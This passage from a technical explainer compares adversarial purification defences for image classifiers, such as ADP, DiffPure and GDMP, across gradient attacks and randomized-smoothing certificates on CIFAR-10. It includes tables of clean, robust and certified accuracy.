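PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value, and BPDA's error can reverse that sign. For example, at a pixel value where raising the fine pattern means going up and raising the coarse pattern means going down, BPDA computes 3 − 1 = +2 and moves the value up. The full gradient is 0.32 − 0.90 = −0.58, so the value should move down. With these numbers, BPDA's sign is correct after five updates and wrong from the sixth onwards.

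BPDA thus uses much of its limited perturbation on patterns that the purifier will remove. More iterations don't help because they repeat the same error, and averaging over noise draws only estimates the wrong direction more precisely. The low accuracy under the full gradient means that some perturbations survive ADP quite well, but BPDA rarely found them.

When a purification chain is too long to differentiate through, the attacker can still choose a better approximation of its gradient. Against another iterative purifier, Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradient over all the intermediate images, instead of using only the last one, to push the whole path towards a wrong label. This reduced accuracy to 3.7%, whereas the purifier's developers had reported 51.02% under a weaker attack computed on the classifier alone.

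### Why AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack followed the full gradient in Lee and Kim's tests, but ADP still had 59.53% accuracy, 26 points higher than under plain PGD. AutoAttack was built for static classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same image, so there is no reason to improve a perturbation once it succeeds. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack isn't designed to make the classifier more confident in its mistake after the label has changed.

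An attack on a randomised purifier can succeed once by chance. If ADP mislabels a perturbed image on 20% of noise draws, an attack that tests the image on 20 draws has about a 99% chance of at least one success. An attack that stops at the first success returns an image that ADP will still label correctly 80% of the time. PGD with EOT keeps raising the average loss for all 200 steps, so its perturbations are more likely to work on a fresh draw.

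A second problem is that AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it finds no successful perturbation. Croce and colleagues found that this had inflated the results of several other defences. The developers of these defences had run AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images, many of which were clean, to the purifier.

Noise also interferes with APGD, which is part of AutoAttack. APGD shortens its steps based on whether the loss has gone up, but with few draws per step the loss rises and falls by chance. The problem is probably too little averaging rather than APGD itself, since Croce and colleagues reached 33.7% with APGD and 200 draws. Lee and Kim's AutoAttack used 20 draws and half as many iterations as their PGD, which may explain some of the gap. They recommend PGD with EOT, differentiated through the whole purifier, as the standard test for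 this family of purifiers, and they found the same ranking of attacks on a later diffusion purifier.

### What a robust accuracy of 34% is worth

ADP lost about half of its claimed robustness. That would move it from first place in the 2021 comparison to well below Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained classifier, which scored 45.8%.

The same classifier without ADP, however, scores 0%. The purifier was trained without attacked images or labels, and the classifier had not been trained to resist attacks either. Of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested, ADP improved its underlying classifier the most, by a wide margin. The next largest gain was 5.6 points, against perturbations a quarter of the size. Five of the other defences started from classifiers that were already robust, and none of the five improved them.

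ADP is also more robust to smaller attacks. When Lee and Kim limited perturbations to a Euclidean length of 0.5, accuracy under PGD with EOT was 73.32%. For comparison, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has a length of 1.74. A larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, raised accuracy under the usual 8/255 limit from 33.48% to 37.11%.

Someone choosing a defence today would compare ADP with current adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, accepts neither randomised defences nor ones that run an optimisation at test time, so ADP does not appear on it. These were the leading results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026, next to the re-evaluated ADP:

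| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| ADP with WideResNet-28-10, tested by Croce and colleagues | 86.9 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 |

A robust accuracy of 33.7% would put ADP at about 92nd out of 99 entries. The top model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A perfect classifier would not reach 100% on this test. The 2024 paper found that people label only about 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly, because some of the perturbed images no longer fit their original labels.

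ADP also compares badly on clean accuracy, although Yoon and colleagues expected purification to harm ordinary images less than adversarial training does. *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy substantially, even when the robust and ordinary models share an architecture. But the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench is only 2.6 points below the ordinary one, while ADP with σ = 0.25 was 9.7 points below its undefended classifier in the 2021 tests. Adversarial training was already ahead in 2021, when the 64.08% classifier in Yoon and colleagues' own comparison had a clean accuracy of 89.48%, three points above ADP's.

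ADP is still more convenient during development than adversarial training. The leading adversarially trained model needed 300 million synthetic training images, and the best WideResNet-28-10 needed 20 million. Such classifiers must also be trained with attacks in mind from the start, whereas ADP can protect an existing classifier if its owner can accept much slower classification.

ADP's results on other datasets need the same caution. On CIFAR-100, Yoon and colleagues measured 39.72% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, compared with 28.88% for an adversarially trained classifier. They report 96.41% on MNIST and 86.62% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes), but only against an attacker who ignores the purifier. Both re-evaluations of ADP used only CIFAR-10.

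### Fog, blur and ordinary noise

CIFAR-10-C tests 15 common image corruptions that don't come from an attacker. ADP scored higher on these without injected noise (80.49%) than with it (77.45%). The table shows Yoon and colleagues' results by type of corruption, in per cent. "Digital" covers low contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

| System | Average | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
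|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 71.89 | 42.37 | 72.74 | 86.23 | 78.83 |
| ADP, no added noise | 80.49 | 84.58 | 73.12 | 86.39 | 78.89 |
| ADP, σ = 0.25 | 77.45 | 84.68 | 75.52 | 77.98 | 73.42 |
| Adversarially trained, with extra unlabelled photographs | 80.40 | 81.20 | 83.44 | 80.19 | 76.98 |
| Classifier trained with AugMix | 88.78 | 84.66 | 89.68 | 90.93 | 88.47 |

Without injected noise, ADP acts as a plain denoiser. It doubles accuracy on the three kinds of noisy image and changes the other results by less than half a point. The noisy images account for 98% of its improvement over the undefended classifier. The score network apparently detects little noise in a blurred or foggy photograph, so it barely changes it.

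ADP injects noise everywhere, which helps when the damage is in the fine detail, because the noise covers the damage and the score network then fills in plausible detail. Accuracy rose from 52.36% to 66.19% on images seen through frosted glass, from 71.26% to 84.08% on images with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), and from 77.74% to 83.21% on images with JPEG artefacts.

The version with injected noise loses steeply on fog and low contrast, which cancels its gains elsewhere. Averaged over the other 13 corruptions, it is slightly ahead, at about 81% to 80%. In a normal photograph, an object that differs from its background by 0.25 in brightness stands out about as strongly as noise with σ = 0.25. If fog reduces the contrast to 30% of its original level, the difference shrinks to 0.075, less than a third of the noise level. The score network may then remove the object's outline along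 with the noise.

Adversarially trained classifiers have the same weakness. The one in the table scored 65.90% on fog and 49.01% on low contrast, close to ADP with injected noise and far below the undefended classifier. Both defences make the system less sensitive to the faint patterns that attackers add, but fog also reduces a photograph's own content to faint patterns. For corruptions alone, training the classifier on varied images works better. AugMix gave 88.78% when used to train the classifier, but only 82.63% when Yoon and colleagues used it to train ADP's score network.

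## Can a score-network purifier come with a guarantee?

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain length can change a classifier's prediction for a given image. Yoon and colleagues note that ADP can be certified because it begins by adding Gaussian noise, which makes it a form of randomized smoothing.

### Randomized smoothing

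Take any classifier f and build a second, smoothed classifier g from it. To label an image x, g considers all noisy copies x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and picks the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + ε) = c )

Suppose f gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same label to every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

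R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If we set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, the radius simplifies to σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share p_A of the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With that classifier, the top label's share falls to

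Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves the top label with a probability of at least 61%. The theorem covers the worst possible f, so it needs no assumptions about f and holds even if the attacker has access to gradients. However, it does require that the attacker not know the noise in advance.

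Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They guess the top label from 100 noisy copies, then count how often f gives that label to 100,000 new ones. They use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A and put that bound into the formula. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If the bound is one half or less, the image gets no certificate. The procedure took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that receive the correct label and a certificate of at least that radius.

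### ADP as one classifier

The function f can include a denoiser, as long as the denoiser acts after the noise is added. After ADP adds ε to a copy of the image, it clips the pixel values, computes each step size from the current image, makes the updates, decides when to stop and classifies the result. All of these operations depend only on x + ε, so together they form a deterministic function from a noisy image to a label, and the theorem applies to that function. Adaptive step sizes don't change this, because the same noisy image always produces the same ones.

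The theorem allows f to be random, so a purifier that adds fresh Langevin noise at every update could also have a certificate, provided it starts by adding Gaussian noise of a fixed strength.

The theorem requires the same σ for x and every perturbed version of x. ADP's optional detector breaks this condition because it chooses σ after measuring the incoming image, so an attacker may be able to change σ by pushing the image across the detector's threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't certify ADP with the detector, or SSNI, which also varies the noise by image. Later work, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), extends certification to noise levels that vary between images.

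### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers work poorly as f because their training images rarely contain heavy noise, which makes p_A low. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images to raise p_A. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, using a separate denoiser for each noise level.

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, not the adversarial perturbation. This is a considerable advantage for score networks, because they are trained on random noise rather than on attacks.

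A good pixel-level denoiser may still leave errors that matter to the classifier, as Liao and colleagues found with HGD. Salman and colleagues tried two losses. The first is the usual mean squared error between the denoised image and the original. The second, the stability loss, is

E[ ℓ( F(D(x + ε)), f(x) ) ]

where D is the denoiser, F gives the classifier's probabilities, f(x) is its label for the clean image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when F gives that label a low probability. This needs no true labels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, denoisers trained on the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy than those trained on squared error, even when the latter received some further training on the stability loss.

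The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, so for classifiers that can only be queried, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using substitute models, which for CIFAR-10 were 14 ordinary classifiers. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the underlying models.

### One score network for every noise level

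A network trained on many noise levels removes the need for a separate denoiser at each level. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) had already applied a smoothed classifier to images denoised with Tweedie's formula, with the gradient of a learned energy function supplying the score. *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Kyungmin Lee, 2021) used NCSNv2, the same design as ADP's score network.

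The one-step version applies Tweedie's formula once, so each noisy copy needs a single pass through the score network. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each Euclidean radius. All the systems use a ResNet-110, a standard convolutional classifier.

| System | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
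| Denoised smoothing, classifier queried only | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Denoised smoothing, full access to classifier | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| One-step score network | 60 | 42 | 28 | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 18 | 13 |

Up to a radius of 1.00, the score network did at least as well as denoisers trained for the particular classifier, even though it was trained without one. At larger radii, it did worse than they did. On ImageNet, it beat denoised smoothing at every radius compared. At a radius of 0.50, it reached 41%, compared with 33% for denoised smoothing and 52% for a classifier trained on noisy images.

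Part of the gain may come from a better network, since Salman and colleagues used two common denoisers and expected others might do better. Lee tested the benefit of multiple noise levels separately by training score networks on single levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, and found that the network trained on many levels gave higher certified accuracy. More accurate classifiers also did better with the same denoiser.

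Lee's multi-step version looks for an image that is both probable in itself and a plausible source of the noisy image y. For Gaussian noise, each update is

x ← x + α ( s(x; σᵢ) + (y − x)/σ² )

where s(x; σᵢ) is the estimated score at noise level σᵢ. Lee makes one update at each of 32 levels, from 1.0 down to 0.01. High levels give useful directions while the image is still noisy, and low levels allow a more exact final result. The second term pulls the image back towards y, which limits how far it can drift from the evidence. ADP's updates have no such term.

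The one-step formula holds only for Gaussian noise. The multi-step version can also use Laplace or uniform noise if its second term is changed to match. These noise types give certificates for the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of their Euclidean length. Lee reports the multi-step results only as curves, and describes the method overall as better than the original denoised smoothing and comparable to training classifiers on noise.

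### ADP's certificates

Yoon and colleagues compared ADP with two kinds of smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent at each noise level.

| System | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93 | 86 | 62 | 27 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 81 | 75 | 65 | 47 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 84 | 77 | 68 | 50 |

The paper labels these figures "robust accuracy" in the caption and "standard accuracy" in the text, and gives no radius in either place. They are almost certainly accuracies on clean images. ADP's 86% at σ = 0.25 matches its clean accuracy of 86.14% in the main results. Salman and colleagues report clean accuracies of 77%, 65% and 45% for classifiers trained on noisy images, close to the 75%, 65% and 47% in this table. The table therefore shows that ADP is more accurate than these classifiers under moderate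 noise and less accurate under heavy noise, but it doesn't give the radius its certificates cover.

Clipping may explain some of the fall at high noise levels. Noise with σ = 0.25 pushes a mid-grey pixel value outside the range 0 to 1 in about 5% of draws, and noise with σ = 1.0 does so in 62%. If ADP clips values to that range here, as it does in the main experiments, then the images at σ = 1.0 consist mostly of pure black and white values, unlike the images the score network was trained on.

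Yoon and colleagues plot the certificates as curves for σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, using 100 noisy copies of each of 100 test images. They conclude that ADP outperforms Cohen and colleagues' classifiers at σ = 0.12 and is comparable at σ = 0.25. With only 100 images, the choice of images alone could easily shift a certified accuracy near 50% by five points.

### What 100 draws can prove

The number of draws also limits the radius. Suppose that f gives the top label to a share p of all noisy copies. The chance that n random copies all get that label is pⁿ. For a 99.9% confidence bound, find the p for which this chance is 0.1%:

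pⁿ = 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/n)

For n = 100, the bound is about 0.933. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.50, the largest possible radius is 1.50σ, which is 0.375 for σ = 0.25 and 0.18 for σ = 0.12. This limit holds even if every possible noisy copy would get the right label.

The table gives the largest radius for σ = 0.25 when all draws agree. The last column assumes ADP makes ten updates per copy, each with two passes through the score network.

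| Draws | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | ADP's score-network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 2,000,000 |

If only 95 of 100 copies agree, the bound drops to about 0.845 and the radius to 0.25. With fewer than 66 matching votes, the image gets no certificate. Yoon and colleagues don't state a confidence level for their curves. If they put the raw vote shares into the formula, 100 matching votes would give an infinite radius. Whatever method they used, any part of the σ = 0.25 curve beyond 0.375 cannot be a certificate at 99.9% confidence.

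The computation required is a likely reason for using so few draws. Lee used 10,000 draws per image and calls even that a compromise forced by computing limits. With that many draws, the one-step version needs 10,000 passes through the score network per image, while ADP would need 200,000.

More draws would still be worthwhile for small perturbations. Lee and Kim measured 73.32% accuracy for ADP under attacks with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. About 300 draws that all agree would be enough to certify an image at that length. Certified accuracy would give a lower bound for the smoothed version of ADP, which could be compared with the upper bound from the attack.

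### Why the certificate does not cover an 8/255 attack

An 8/255 attack can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, more than four times the largest radius that ADP could certify with its 100 draws at σ = 0.25. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.375 covers a change of only about 1.7/255 per value.

More draws would not help much at this noise level. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.25 would require such a large lead for the top label that it would take about four trillion draws, all in agreement, to prove it. With σ = 0.5, it would take about 27,000 draws, again all in agreement. With σ = 1.0, a vote share of about 96% is enough, but ADP labels only 27% of images correctly at that level, so its certified accuracy cannot exceed 27%.

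Certifying a radius larger than R would require more information about the purifier and classifier than their vote shares. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier has the same vote shares on the original image but gives a different answer on the perturbed one.

### Ten draws are not the certified classifier

A certificate describes g, which takes the vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but the ADP system used in practice cleans only ten copies. Suppose an attack within the certified radius leaves the right label with 60% of g's votes and one wrong label with the rest. Then g is correct, as certified, but a vote over ten random copies gives the wrong label a majority about 17% of the time and ties about another 20%.

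Cohen and colleagues deal with this by letting their prediction procedure abstain when the vote is too close, whereas ADP always returns a label. As a result, their procedure rarely returns a label that differs from g's, but an attacker can force it to abstain often.

ADP also averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting votes. A footnote in the paper by Cohen and colleagues describes a more general theorem that covers such averages, so the average of the softmax probabilities over infinitely many draws could have its own certificate. To get it, the defender would have to estimate the mean probability rather than use vote counts, and ten draws are far too few. Even if all ten copies give the top label a probability of 100%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, shows only that the true mean exceeds 41%, at 99.9% confidence.

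### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models have largely taken over the denoiser's role in this work. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe the standard method, which Carlini and others proposed in 2022. A diffusion model trains on images of the form

x_t = a x + b z

where z is unit-variance noise and the weights a and b depend on the step t. To denoise x + ε, the defender finds the step at which b/a is closest to σ and multiplies the noisy image by a, which turns it into an ordinary input for that step. The network estimates the noise as ẑ, and a single calculation gives the clean image:

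x̂ = (x_t − b ẑ)/a = x + σ (z − ẑ)

This is Tweedie's formula again, so the method amounts to Lee's one-step denoiser with a newer network. One model again handles many noise levels. Running the diffusion model's full chain of steps would take longer and let errors build up.

The last expression also shows that any error in the noise estimate ends up in the cleaned image, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and denoised them, and the results moved farther from the originals as σ increased. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs then receives images unlike its training data. The stability loss would address this, but retraining a diffusion model with it takes a lot of compute, so the researchers adapt the classifier instead. They search for noise that leads to the most damaging denoised images and train the classifier on those.

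They report that this improves certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet beyond the previous best results for Euclidean perturbations, but it requires changing the classifier, which denoised smoothing was meant to avoid.

The networks have also grown. For CIFAR-10, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, compared with 29.7 million and 36.5 million in ADP. For ImageNet, it uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and it certifies each image with 10,000 draws.

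Strong noise still hurts performance, even when a diffusion model does the denoising. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), accuracy on unattacked images was 94.89% without denoising, 95.54% after denoising at a low noise level, and 80.60% after denoising at a high one. Image segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval also got worse at the high level.

Certification no longer needs a large computer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and reports a certified accuracy of 77.0% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations whose absolute pixel changes add up to at most 3. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 gives a total of 96, far above that limit.

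## What changes when a full reverse diffusion replaces the few steps?

A year after ADP appeared, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier built from a diffusion model. Like ADP, DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image and removes it with a network trained by denoising score matching. But it follows a fixed schedule of about 100 steps and adds fresh noise at every step.

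### From a chosen time back to zero

A diffusion model uses a time variable t that runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, almost pure noise. DiffPure takes the incoming image x to a chosen time t* in one calculation:

x(t*) = c x + √(1 − c²) z

Here z is unit-variance noise, and c falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. The purifier then solves the reverse SDE from t* back to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) [ x + 2 ∇log p_t(x) ] dt + √β(t) dw

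where p_t is the density of images noised to time t, β(t) is the rate at which the schedule adds noise, and dw is fresh random noise. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative. The network takes the time as an input along with the image, and returns the score for that noise level.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 and a step size of 0.001, or 100 steps. They put a diffusion model that others had trained in front of an ordinary classifier, as Yoon and colleagues had done with their score network.

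### The two updates side by side

Yoon and colleagues obtained ADP's step by requiring the network's output to shrink by a fixed fraction. The same step follows from the equations behind diffusion models. The short derivation below comes from neither paper.

Let q be the density of photographs with added noise of strength σ. As σ grows, the density spreads out in the way heat does:

∂q/∂σ = σ ∇·(∇q) = σ ∇·(q ∇log q)

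Now suppose that no noise is involved and every image simply moves with some velocity v as σ changes. Probability can't appear or vanish, so

∂q/∂σ = −∇·(q v)

The two equations agree if v = −σ ∇log q. NCSNv2's output s(x) approximates σ times the score, so

dx/dσ = −σ ∇log q(x) = −s(x)

This is the probability-flow equation, the noise-free counterpart of the reverse SDE. A collection of noisy images that follows it has the right distribution at every noise level. Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure that uses this equation, written in terms of t. Dividing their image by c converts their form into this one.

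The simplest way to solve such an equation is an Euler step, which treats s(x) as constant over a short interval. Going from noise level σᵢ down to σⱼ gives

x ← x + (σᵢ − σⱼ) s(x)

ADP's update, x + α s(x), is an Euler step to the noise level σᵢ − α. With α = λσᵢ, the new level is (1 − λ)σᵢ, so each step cuts the noise by a fixed fraction λ. ADP probably overestimates σ, which would make the real fraction larger than the nominal 5%, but the update has the same form either way.

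In this notation, a short step of the reverse SDE is

x ← x + 2(σᵢ − σⱼ) s(x) + √(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) z

with a new draw of z each time. It moves twice as far along the output and then puts some noise back. Half of the movement is the Euler step above. The other half, together with the fresh noise, is a Langevin update, which leaves the noise level unchanged but exchanges a little old noise for new. DiffPure therefore follows the same kind of descent as ADP, and also refreshes the noise all the way down.

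| | ADP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added first (pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.25 | About 0.17 |
| Fresh noise while cleaning | None | At every step |
| Noise level during cleaning | Estimated from the network's output | Fixed by the schedule and given to the network |
| End point | None fixed, since each step removes a share of what is left | t = 0 |
| Steps per copy | About ten | 100 |
| Copies per image | Ten | One |
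| Network passes | 200, in ten parallel chains of 20 | 100, in a single chain |

DiffPure needs fewer passes in total than ADP, but it can't run them in parallel. By the conversion below, its first step removes only about 1% of the noise, and its last takes the noise level from about 0.005 to zero. ADP removes at least 5% of the noise per step if its rule works as intended, but never removes all of it.

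Using a known noise level may also prevent one kind of attack. ADP's network infers the noise level from the image, so a perturbation could in principle distort that estimate and therefore the step size. DiffPure uses a predetermined noise schedule, which an attacker can't change.

### Putting the noise on one scale

The 0.17 in the table takes some conversion, because DiffPure shrinks the image while adding noise. Nie and colleagues use a rate β(t) that rises linearly. Lee and Kim, who tested the same type of network, give its range as 0.0001 to 0.02 per step over 1,000 steps. In continuous time, that is 0.1 to 20. Up to t* = 0.1 the total is

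∫ β(t) dt = 0.1 × 0.1 + 19.9 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.1095

so c² = exp(−0.1095), or about 0.896. The noise has strength √(1 − 0.896) = 0.322, and the image has shrunk to 0.947 of its former contrast. Relative to the image, the noise is 0.322/0.947 = 0.34. These diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, which is twice ADP's range, so the equivalent noise on ADP's scale is 0.17. ADP's own 0.25 would correspond to a t* of about 0.145.

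At equal noise, the two methods' clean accuracies look similar. DiffPure scored 89.02% on unattacked images at t* = 0.1, where the noise is about 0.17. ADP scored 90.36% with σ = 0.15 and 86.80% with σ = 0.20, so it would score about 89% at 0.17. At t* = 0.075, where the noise is about 0.13, DiffPure scored 91.03%, which is also close to what ADP's figures suggest. But ADP's scores come from averaging over ten copies, which raises clean accuracy, so a single image cleaned by DiffPure is probably better than a single image cleaned by ADP.

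Nie and colleagues justify the added noise with a theorem that the difference between the distributions of noised clean images and noised attacked images, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, never increases as t grows. The same is true of ADP's noise, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either method. It also doesn't show that the two distributions are close at t* = 0.1. For a single image, a perturbation of length 1.74 is still about ten times the noise along the attack's direction.

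### What the fresh noise does

The simple model used earlier for ADP's added noise shows how refreshing the noise affects a perturbation. If clean images vary along some direction with standard deviation a, a single step to the conditional mean keeps a fraction k = a²/(a² + σ²) of a perturbation in that direction. The exact solution of the reverse SDE also keeps k on average, while the exact solution of the probability-flow equation keeps a larger fraction, √k.

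| Variation of clean images, a | Reverse SDE, σ = 0.17 | Reverse SDE, σ = 0.25 | Probability flow, σ = 0.17 | Probability flow, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fine detail) | 26% | 14% | 51% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 59% | 87% | 77% |
| 1 (coarse features) | 97% | 94% | 99% | 97% |

If ADP follows the probability flow closely, it keeps about 37% of a perturbation in fine detail, compared with 26% for DiffPure, even though ADP starts with more noise. Ten steps that each remove a quarter of the noise would keep about 35%, so ADP's large steps hardly change the comparison. Neither method removes much of a perturbation in coarse patterns. The reverse SDE also discards more of the image's genuine detail and replaces it with random detail, which should lower accuracy on clean images somewhat.

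In the two-point example, again with σ = 0.5, the probability flow preserves sign, so it takes every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1. The reverse SDE returns +1 or −1 at random, each with the probability that the observed value came from it. On ordinary noisy values, the flow is wrong 2.3% of the time and the SDE about 3.4%. But if an attacker shifts a value that began as +1 to −0.1, the flow is always wrong, while the SDE still returns +1 about 31% of the time. The SDE's fresh noise gives some protection on any single run, though a vote over many runs would again be wrong.

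Fresh noise also makes the path harder to predict. If there were only one clean image, three quarters of the remaining variance would come from noise added along the way by the time the reverse SDE had halved the noise level. An attacker who knew only the starting noise would then know little about the remaining noise.

### DiffPure's own tests

Under BPDA with EOT, DiffPure scored 81.40%, while Nie and colleagues quote 70.01% for ADP from Yoon and colleagues' paper. At equal noise (σ = 0.17), ADP's accuracy would be only about 62%, which would widen the gap to nearly 20 points. But BPDA's identity approximation is probably worse for DiffPure's 100 steps with fresh noise than for ADP's ten steps without it, so the gap may be due more to the attack than to the purifiers.

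Nie and colleagues also wanted to follow the true gradient. To save memory they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second SDE and needs the same memory however many steps there are. With this gradient and AutoAttack, they compared three ways of cleaning images with the same diffusion model:

| Cleaning process | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
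| Reverse SDE (DiffPure) | 89.02 | 70.64 |
| Probability flow | 90.79 | 39.86 |
| Langevin updates at t = 0 | 87.36 | 38.54 |

The probability-flow version adds the same starting noise as DiffPure but none afterwards, which makes it the closest of the three to ADP. It scored slightly higher than DiffPure on clean images but 31 points lower under attack. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of randomness.

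The Langevin version is closer to the older purifiers than to ADP. It adds no noise at the start, and at every step it uses the score for nearly clean images. Nie and colleagues suspect that this makes it worse at handling noisy or attacked inputs. They tried 96 combinations of three settings, one of which controlled how strongly the image is pulled back towards the attacked input. In the best combination, this pull was almost zero.

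Against DiffPure, the query-based Square attack was weaker than the gradient attack, leaving accuracy at 85.42%. DiffPure therefore passed the kind of check that ADP without added noise had failed. Nie and colleagues also tested the adjoint gradient on a one-dimensional Gaussian, where the exact gradient is known, and found that the error fell steadily as they shortened the steps.

### The same attack on three purifiers

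Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure by differentiating directly through a shorter denoising process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but under PGD with EOT it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using the adjoint method. *DiffAttack* (2023), which proposed another attack on diffusion purifiers, also attributes the failure of standard attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

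Lee and Kim also attacked GDMP, a purifier that Wang and others proposed in 2022. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) explains that Wang and his co-authors wanted to avoid choosing between a long diffusion, which removes the attack, and a short one, which preserves the image, so they guided the reverse process with the attacked image. At each step, GDMP nudges the image closer to a target based on the input. The distance can be the mean squared error (MSE) or a measure based on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns.

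The table gives Lee and Kim's results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, in per cent.

| Purifier | Clean | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 85.66 | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP, no guidance | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| GDMP, MSE guidance | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| GDMP, SSIM guidance | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

GDMP with its usual MSE guidance did worse than ADP, so a full reverse diffusion doesn't by itself make a purifier more robust. The main reason is the guidance term, which ADP doesn't have. This term pulls the image back towards the input, which contains the attack. The better the guidance preserved clean images, the more of the attack it left in.

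The accuracies of the three versions of GDMP differ by less than two points under BPDA, but they are about 38%, 24% and 7% under the better attack. This is a strong reason to discount the BPDA comparison between DiffPure and ADP.

DiffPure's 13-point lead over ADP is too large to be due to chance in the choice of the 512 test images. DiffPure also led with the larger WideResNet-70-16 as classifier (51.13% to 37.11%) and against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 (79.45% to 73.32%).

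It is harder to tell why DiffPure leads ADP, because it has a different network, less starting noise, a fixed schedule, ten times as many steps and fresh noise at each step. The gradients used to attack the two also differ. Lee and Kim could differentiate through ADP exactly, but ran out of memory at 20 denoising steps when attacking the diffusion purifiers. Attacks that used more denoising steps were usually slightly stronger in their tests, so an exact gradient might lower DiffPure's accuracy further and reduce its lead.

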